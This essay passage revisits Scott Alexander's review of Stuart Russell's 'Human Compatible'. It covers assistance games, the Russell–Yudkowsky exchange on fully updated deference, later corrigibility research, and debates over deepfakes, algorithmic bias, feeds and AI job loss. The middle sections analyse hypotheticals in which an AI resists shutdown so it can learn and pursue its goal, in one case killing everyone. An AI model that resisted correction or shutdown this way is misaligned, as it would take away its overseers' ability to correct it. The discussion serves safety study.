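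A commenter on the newsletter raised a harder case, in which a machine uses concepts very unlike human ones and predicts people's behaviour as well as a human observer would, but still attributes to them values they don't have. Shah counted this as a wrong belief. The commenter replied that calling it "wrong" might lead people to expect more data to fix it. That is a fair worry, because evidence can't distinguish between two models that make the same predictions.

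Shah also doubted whether the proposal suits the way people build AI. In his book, Russell expects several conceptual breakthroughs before superintelligence, but Shah could imagine powerful systems coming from learning alone. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, is in effect a search for a program that scores well in training, and the intelligence is in the program it finds. For Russell's idea to work, that program would have to be uncertain about what people want. But training checks only how the program behaves on the training examples, and many programs would behave the same way on those examples without reasoning as Russell wants.

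In a later comment, Shah called assistance games "math poetry about what we want". They describe a good machine precisely, but not how to build it. He wasn't bothered that such a machine might refuse to be switched off, since loving parents don't kill themselves because a furious toddler wishes they were dead. He also expected a well-specified machine to be patient. If it had a billion years to improve the universe, it would be worth spending a thousand of them learning one fact about human preferences if that had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the result. He worried about the margin for error, because a slightly wrong account of how behaviour reveals preferences might still lead to catastrophe.

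### Alexander returns to the question

Alexander took up the dispute on 3 October 2022 in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a post on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten. He tried to explain MIRI's objection to the work of Russell's research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and admitted that the objection had taken him a very long time to understand.

Alexander begins with two ways AI alignment could succeed. A sovereign AI is so good that nobody would ever want to stop it. It treats commands as information about what people want, and it would let them reprogram it only if that was really best for them. A corrigible AI may have the wrong goal, but it lets people stop and change it. Alexander says nobody realistically expects to get a sovereign on the first try, or the thousandth, so people need a corrigible AI while they keep trying.

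In his main example, an AI considers it equally likely that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The AI could keep making blue paperclips, switch to red paperclips, switch to yellow staples, make half of each, or let the programmer turn it off.

Carrying on would be stupid. If the two remaining theories are equally likely and the wrong product is worth nothing, the next three options each achieve half of the best possible result on average. The machine would therefore do better to let itself be turned off if people would achieve more than half on their own. With a million theories, guessing would do far worse, so being turned off would be better even if people would achieve very little on their own.

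MIRI's objection adds a sixth option, which is to resist shutdown, learn which theory is right, and then act on it. This achieves nearly the best possible result, so people on their own would have to do almost as well as a superintelligence for shutdown to be worthwhile. Alexander illustrates the danger with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It asks for the colour, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. He admits the example is outrageous, but argues that an AI whose goal was only 1% or 0.1% wrong would resist for the same reason.

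He also reports that MIRI doubts anyone knows how to build such a machine, or how to build it correctly. Assistance games assume that a person has a utility function, meaning a consistent ranking of outcomes, and Alexander doubts that people do. He had spent the day writing and deleting drafts while cursing at his keyboard, and he wondered whether an observer should conclude that this was what he wanted. Somebody has to choose the rules for interpreting such behaviour and get them right the first time. *The Specification Trap* (2025) develops this point using Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure. A machine can be uncertain about which utility function people have, but within this framework it cannot represent the possibility that they have none.

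### Russell and Yudkowsky's exchange

Alexander published Russell's objections to a draft of the post, with Yudkowsky's answers.

Russell first disputed the claim that nobody knows how to make AI play assistance games. He argued that this is true of deep learning at most, and that systems such as AlphaZero, which plays board games, combine deep learning with old-fashioned search. Yudkowsky conceded that researchers can train systems that seem to pursue clear goals in clearly defined artificial worlds, but he doubted that these methods would stay reliable in a general intelligence. He also said that nobody knows how to make such a system care about real paperclips rather than a webcam's picture of them.

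Russell and Yudkowsky next argued over Alexander's claim that learning human values only moves the problem up a level. Russell compared the problem to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down a correct algorithm is obviously progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, and that finding one would bring people closer to a good sovereign. But he said it would do nothing to make the machine accept shutdown. If the rule were wrong, the machine would learn the wrong goal and pursue it.

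Russell's remaining objection was that the machine would let people switch it off. It starts with weak beliefs, so it acts cautiously and asks permission while it can still learn more. Yudkowsky replied that it stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which may be long before it is certain, and that it will protect itself in the meantime. Russell then pointed out that "do nothing, keep observing" is itself an action. If that action might do harm, the machine will ask about it first, and if it is guaranteed to be harmless, he saw no problem. This answer works if the machine trusts people to judge whether it should keep observing, but it has no reason to ask them if, according to its model, they are mistaken in wanting to switch it off.

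Alexander thought Russell was right unless the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing could correct, in which case Yudkowsky was. Russell said that MIRI's example required a prior that gave zero probability to every possibility except that people want the universe filled with paperclips. He added that people who got 99.9% of what the ideal machine would give them would probably still be far better off than on their own. Yudkowsky answered that any rule anybody knows how to state would end up so far from human values that maximizing the result would destroy everything people care about.

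Russell's 99.9% measures what people get, while Alexander's 0.1% measures how far the machine's goal is from the right one. A slightly wrong goal can cause an enormous loss if it leaves out something essential, so Russell's figure doesn't show that small errors are safe. Yudkowsky didn't prove that every rule must fail so badly, either.

Alexander declined to judge between two people who knew so much more than he did. That is reasonable on the question of whether a good prior is possible, but he could have said more about the off switch. Russell's replies mostly explain why the machine's model should not be badly wrong, and they give little reason to think the switch would still work if the model were badly wrong.

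In 2020 Alexander wrote that Russell's approach succeeded at "some of the very hard things", and he treated the choice of prior as an implementation hurdle. By 2022 he thought the whole dispute depended on that choice. He had moved from enthusiasm to suspended judgment, though his own explanation of why the machine would resist correction sounds much closer to Yudkowsky's view.

Many of Russell's students seem to have agreed with Yudkowsky. One of them, replying to the post, reported that in another student's informal survey at CHAI, two-thirds of respondents were closer to Yudkowsky's position than to Russell's. The student who replied thought less than half of the centre worked specifically on the dangers of very advanced AI, and perhaps a quarter of those people worked on assistance games. He also warned that Russell's views were more nuanced than the exchange suggested.

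### Is it an objection to uncertainty?

A post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, argues that fully updated deference is a weak objection to making machines uncertain about their goals. In Yudkowsky's example, the true human goal isn't among the three that the machine considers. If it were, a machine that refused to shut down because it thought shutdown would be bad by that goal would be either right or mistaken. Shutdown really would be bad if the machine were right, and a more capable machine should be less likely to be mistaken. That leaves the problem of choosing a prior and the risk that developers will favour machines that get things done over machines with accurate beliefs.

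One commenter replied that the machine's goal partly determines what counts as a mistake. A machine with the wrong rule for learning values could reason perfectly and still resist correction, and if people knew how to write the right rule, they wouldn't need the off switch. Another commenter explained that researchers care about the objection because many of them expect to get the prior wrong and had hoped a corrigible machine would let them fix the error. Yudkowsky's argument shows that uncertainty about goals does not provide this safeguard. The post's author largely accepted this and said the remaining disagreement might only be about how to explain the problem.

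The same commenter had discussed the matter with Russell and understood him to believe that cognitive science might keep up with AI, so that people would always have a good enough account of human values for the machines of the day. This defence is more modest and more plausible. The method would only have to work for a while, rather than for a machine that has learned everything. But the defence depends on cognitive science advancing as fast as AI.

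### Research since 2022

Some researchers have tried to make machines accept correction without relying on uncertainty about their goals. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a machine five separate goals in strict order of importance, with waiting for human approval first and doing the task last. Nayebi proved that in a one-step off-switch game this machine always waits, even if the person makes mistakes or knows less than it does. This removes the incentive to learn and then stop deferring, because no gain on the task can outweigh the loss from failing to wait. But the machine would wait for the toddler in Russell's self-driving car as readily as for an adult, and Nayebi's proof that it benefits people assumes that the person switches it off whenever they should expect that to turn out better. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's alternative,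 a machine that has no preference about how long it runs.

Other work has made assistance games more practical. *AssistanceZero* is the largest test so far. In it, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without being given the design. The house had more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible designs, while earlier studies used fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant learns to predict both the design and the person's next action, then searches ahead for a useful move.

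In simulation, a model of a human player needed about 245 building actions alone and 179 with this assistant, which built 26% of the house. An assistant that had learned by imitating a human expert built only 3%. Laidlaw and colleagues then asked real people to build the same house alone and with different helpers. The participants rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. The new assistant also learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

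This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of possible goals. But it barely tests Yudkowsky's objection, because nobody tried to switch the assistant off, and because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant began with roughly the right idea of what people might want.

The mathematics has limits too. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a class of games that a machine can solve exactly after a single human action, but exact solutions are out of reach in general. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, which Russell co-wrote, guarantees about 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would earn over many rounds. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in computer science is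 false. The guarantee holds only if the person also follows a prescribed learning method. It allows people's preferences to change over time, but not in response to the assistant's actions, so it doesn't cover a machine that manipulates what people want.

Developers do not generally train today's language models this way. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual training on human feedback discourages a model from asking questions, because it rewards a single good reply. They left applying assistance games to language models for future work. According to *DiscoverLLM* (2026), current assistants mostly learn to carry out instructions and elicit them from users, although users often start without a fully formed goal. This also fits poorly with assistance games, which assume that the person knows the goal from the start.

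Developers can add some of Russell's idea to a finished model. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, had a language model list what a user might mean, imagine how the user might answer a question, and ask it only if the expected improvement was worth the user's trouble. On a set of household planning tasks with simulated users, this method satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often when they reasoned more.

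## Was the review right to worry about the book's use of present-day harms?

The fourth part of Alexander's review criticizes what he calls "an irrelevant middle chapter" of *Human Compatible*, on the misuse of AI. The chapter covers surveillance, drones, deepfakes (realistic forged video or audio), algorithmic bias, job loss and social media algorithms, and Russell asks readers to treat the list as a call to act. Alexander found some of this worrying, but he thought the press had inflated four of the items and that Russell was drawing on the resulting alarm. He concedes that a careful reader will see that Russell appreciates most of the objections, but thinks a less careful reader will miss this. In his parody of the chapter, a shouted warning that AI could be killing your family is followed by a quiet admission that studies don't quite bear this out, and then by more shouting. The complaint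 applies to more than this chapter, because Russell makes the whole book sound normal by starting from familiar problems like these.

The review doesn't mention that the harms on the list differ greatly in how well they support Russell's main argument. A recommendation system that maximizes clicks is pursuing a fixed objective that its makers chose badly, which is the fault Russell wants engineers to remove. But somebody who forges a video gets what they wanted from the software. So even if deepfakes are as bad as journalists claimed, they aren't evidence about whether people will keep control of capable machines.

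### Deepfakes

Alexander was most scornful about deepfakes. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had imagined a forged video of the president ordering a nuclear strike, and Alexander asked why commanders would believe it more readily than a forged memo. People could already fake documents and photographs. He wrote that deepfakes had been available for a couple of years with no consequences worse than "a few teenagers using them to make pornography".

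Alexander's estimate was too low even then. *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), by Deeptrace, a company that tracked forged videos, counted 14,678 of them online, and 96% were non-consensual pornography. Alexander identified the main use correctly, but he joked about something that harms the people whose faces appear. The EU has since banned apps that digitally undress people, and the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026) that the ban had taken effect. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The ban doesn't measure how common the harm is, but it suggests that the problem goes beyond a few teenagers, since legislators rarely ban something that limited.

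Fraud is a better test of his argument that video is no worse than older kinds of forgery. CNN reported in *Finance worker pays out $25 million* (2024) that an employee of a multinational company in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected a scam, but was convinced by a video call with the officer and several colleagues, all of them faked. The video succeeded where the written message had failed because people treat a familiar face and voice as proof of identity.

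The same reasoning supports Alexander on nuclear war. Military orders depend on authentication codes, so a convincing deepfake isn't enough to issue one. Deepfakes are most dangerous where seeing or hearing somebody is the only check on who they are.

### Algorithmic bias

Alexander argued that the most popular examples of biased algorithms only show that the algorithms fail to satisfy several conflicting definitions of "unbiased" at once, which no algorithm or person can do.

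Suppose a court uses an algorithm to predict who will reoffend. Groups A and B have 100 people each, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. In each group, the algorithm catches 80% of future reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend, so it treats the groups alike by both measures. In group A it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly. In group B it flags 20, 4 of them wrongly. Among people who would not reoffend, the false alarm rate is therefore 20% in group A (10 of 50) and 5% in group B (4 of 80). As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, equalizing the false alarm rates means making one of the other two measures unequal.

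Some cases of bias have nothing to do with this dilemma. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software scored them as healthier. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The study appeared three months before Alexander's review. It also illustrates Russell's thesis very well, since the software did what its makers specified rather than what they wanted.

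Alexander also said that he had never seen anyone prove, or seriously argue, that algorithms are more biased than humans in general. That is still a reasonable challenge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation, and found that 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, in both accuracy and fairness. The study covers one kind of decision in one place, so it doesn't settle whether algorithms or humans are more biased across medicine, hiring and lending. Comparing average bias also leaves out scale, since a prejudiced judge affects the cases in one courtroom while a hospital algorithm repeats its error in every hospital that installs it.

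### Recommendation systems

On radicalization, Alexander cited a study in which social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism, and others in which YouTube's recommendations did not push viewers towards extremes and might even pull them back. He warned that the first study was partly correlational, and he passed on the objection that YouTube's older algorithms, which the YouTube studies had not covered, were much worse. Support for right-wing populism is also a poor measure of radicalization, because a system could radicalize a small minority without moving the average.

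Experiments since then have given mixed results. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and political behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarization did not change detectably. The chronological feed also showed them more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, which complicates the comparison.

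*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested a more specific change. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, a browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of X, moving posts that expressed hostility to the other party up or down. This shifted the users' feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. So ranking can affect political feeling, at least slightly and for a short time. The effect is larger than Alexander's sources suggested, but much smaller than claimed in the headlines he was mocking.

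Neither experiment tests Russell's version of the worry, that a system rewarded for clicks can do better by changing people until their clicks are easier to predict. Showing that would require evidence of what the system had learned to do over months or years.

### Jobs

The fourth claim Alexander doubted was that automation was destroying jobs. He wrote that the evidence suggested it wasn't, and that most theories of why implied it might not do so in the near future either. His account of the evidence was fair in early 2020, but his forecast looks shakier now.

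*1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, and the gap came mainly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The report points to AI as a possible cause. But the 1.5 million figure assumes that the old trend would have continued, and higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic could also have slowed recruitment. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs since April 2023, so total employment still rose by about 3.7 million.

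Call centres provide a narrower test, since chatbots do much of the same work. Revelio Labs (October 2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, put employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. Offshoring alone can't explain it, because moving jobs abroad would leave the global total roughly unchanged. Still, the timing is only suggestive, and the trend varies by country. The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026) that Philippine contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, by their own association's count. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

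### Crying wolf

Alexander's deeper fear was that warnings about present-day harms could damage AI scientists' credibility. Some people on the right dismiss global warming because climatologists supposedly once worried about global cooling. Alexander called this wrong, since global cooling "was never really a big thing". But he thought people in 2040 might have a point if they asked why they should believe AI scientists about superintelligence when the same scientists had once panicked about deepfakes.

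He then answers himself: "Haha, as if our society actually punished people for being wrong." He says nobody lost status for claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, or for promoting growth mindset (the theory that pupils do better if they believe they can improve) as a cure for everything. He concludes that the strategy probably has no downside, though he still has a "visceral 'ick' reaction" to it.

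The reply is too quick, because his examples suggest that movements keep their standing among people who already agree with them, and Russell's book is for people who don't. The global cooling story also suggests that avoiding mistakes offers only partial protection, since opponents can discredit a field with a mistake it barely made. Still, a real mistake would presumably help them more.

Alexander didn't consider that a writer can also lose credibility by dismissing a harm that then grows, as deepfakes did. If Russell had followed the review's implied advice and cut deepfakes from the book, a reader in 2026 might well wonder why an AI expert had missed them. Describing each harm as no larger or smaller than the evidence supported would have protected him, and Alexander admits that a careful reader can find such descriptions in the chapter.

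Alexander knew it was odd for people who fear superintelligent robots to worry about associating with people who fear fake videos. He argues that extreme claims about the far future are easier to defend than weak claims about the present that the evidence rules out. For example, he says runaway warming in a century is more likely than 75 degrees in San Francisco tomorrow when the forecast is 59. The comparison does show that a dramatic claim can be more probable than a mundane one. But the lack of a refutation is not evidence for a claim that nobody can check for a century.

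Alexander ends by comparing the book to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The movement's "hooks" include the claim that $3,000 saves a life, while its leading thinkers spend much of their time on other things, such as existential risk and plant-based meat. Alexander has no strong opinion on what to do about this difference between the hooks and the work. *Human Compatible* makes him nervous, even though he considers it an extraordinary case of good public relations that still gets its facts right more often than the *New York Times* does on the subject.

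### What readers replied

On LessWrong, one reader posted a comment copied from the blog, urging Alexander to listen to the "ick". Alexander had treated honesty as a way of keeping people's trust. The reader added that other people need accurate information. Readers can combine a writer's evidence with everything else they know only if it is the evidence that actually convinced the writer, not whatever persuades best.

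This objection holds despite Alexander's joke about society, because the damage happens whether or not anybody notices the error. It also applies closely to Russell, who says he came to the problem by realizing that his field had defined its goal wrongly, so deepfakes were not what convinced him. The objection is weaker against examples like the click-maximizing feed, which attract readers but are also evidence for his thesis.

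The reader made the same point about the charity claim. If $3,000 doesn't save a life, people are spending a lot of money based on false information, on top of any mismatch between the hook and the movement's real interests. The reader offered no evidence that the figure was wrong, and later wondered whether the example had been a mistake, since the principle mattered more to them than the numbers. The example works as an illustration because donors act directly on the $3,000 figure, whereas hardly anyone makes a decision based on Russell's page about deepfakes.

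A second reader argued that none of the harms on the list were AI problems. Surveillance happens because people want it, drones kill because people kill, and governments were doctoring photographs in the Soviet era. The reader mocked the opposite view with a story about a council that must regulate a caveman's fire and sharp stone because they give him an unfair advantage. The comment is right that misuse differs from losing control of a machine. But by the same reasoning nuclear weapons are a human problem, and governments still have good reason to control them. Tools change how much harm one person can do and how much skill it takes. Faking a nude photograph of a classmate used to require some skill and patience, and an app removes the need for both. The reader's argument is even weaker for social media, because users don't choose the objective a feed is optimized for, even if they choose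 to use it and know roughly how it works.

In the most original reply, a reader granted that video isn't very important and asked about medicine. Counterfeit drugs were worth about $75 billion a year, according to a 2010 World Health Organization article the reader cited. The reader suggested that somebody might use similar techniques to design a pill that had no active ingredient but passed basic authenticity tests, and described the danger as "a general and reliable method of fakery".

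Another commenter objected that regulators test drugs by giving them to people, and that manufacturers already optimize for the markers that trials measure. That is how new drugs get approved, but a counterfeiter only has to fool whoever checks the shipment. Still, the argument applies less well to chemical tests. A learning system can get good at beating a test that it can run thousands of times quickly, such as a program that detects fake images. A chemical test for the active ingredient takes longer to repeat, and a pill without the ingredient will fail it however clever the design. The method is therefore less general than the reader feared, although it covers faces, voices and documents, which many institutions rely on.

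### Do the warnings compete?

Alexander feared that exaggerating present harms would discredit warnings about extreme ones. Much of the later public criticism has instead targeted the warnings about extreme harms. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told people to stop talking about AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public weighs catastrophic risks, quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". By then, some respectable scientists found talk of extinction embarrassing and considered present harms the serious concern.

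*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people less concerned about present harms. Three experiments in 2024 showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain either no headlines or five headlines on one theme: catastrophe, present harms or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then judged which outcomes AI could cause, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

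The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on people's views of present harms was inconsistent. In the first experiment, people also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. This was the best sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms, but it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. Every group in that experiment considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

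This finding is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument. An essay on LessWrong, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, cites it to argue that people should generally assume such claims are false. But legislatures and funders have to choose among dangers, while survey respondents can rate them all highly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding does not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

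The experiments also can't show whether Alexander was right about credibility. Hoes and Gilardi measured the immediate effect of a few headlines and did not ask whom people trusted. Alexander feared that, over many years, experts would raise a present-day alarm that turned out to be silly, and the public would then discount a bigger warning from the same experts. A proper test would have to show people a failed warning and then measure their trust in the next one.

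Campaigners have found some support for the other half of his view, that present harms make good rhetoric. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when campaigns talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, whereas talk of extinction has not produced sustained mobilization. Several of them work for advocacy or campaign organizations, and message tests measure whether a message moves people, not whether it is true. Their list differs usefully from Russell's in leaving out forged presidential orders and concentrating on things that might happen to the reader.

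### The opposite strategy

In September 2025 Alexander reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI that makes no effort to sound normal. It calls for an immediate ban on research that makes AI more capable. In the review (also available as Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Book Review*, 2025), Alexander places himself among the incrementalists, who see perhaps a 5, 15 or 30 percent chance of catastrophe and want to build a foundation for responding to it. He puts MIRI's estimate at around 95 to 99 percent. He writes that each side sincerely believes its position and also thinks its own message is better public relations. The incrementalists want to stay on good terms with governments and industry, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of focus-group language.

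He had also become impatient with people who say the real danger is something other than superintelligence, such as present-day AI or its misuse, since the danger "could easily be both". This is consistent with his 2020 review, where he objected to weak evidence for present harms but never denied that present and future harms could both be real.

The new book raised a similar problem about evidence with its fictional account of an AI takeover, which depends on a sudden technical advance that Alexander said felt like "a deus ex machina". A commenter who had helped with the draft defended the story as a way to present many catchy ideas, in the hope that each reader would remember at least one. The LessWrong reader of 2020 would have recognized this method and disliked it. A story that readers know is invented misleads them less than an exaggerated fact does, but it still encourages them to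 remember an image instead of an argument.

The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) raised the problem of crying wolf, holding an old error against a new warning. It recalled that Yudkowsky had once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", a forecast far more extreme than anything about deepfakes. The reviewer added that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right", which is the distinction Alexander feared the public would fail to make.

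Asterisk's *More Was Possible* argues against welcoming *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* simply because it draws attention to AI risk. It notes that Alexander recommended the book to general readers despite being much less certain than its authors about the main premise, and it objects that the details matter. Alexander had said something close to this about Russell's chapter five years earlier. He could answer that his review openly stated his disagreements with the book, but people who buy the book without reading the review won't know about them.
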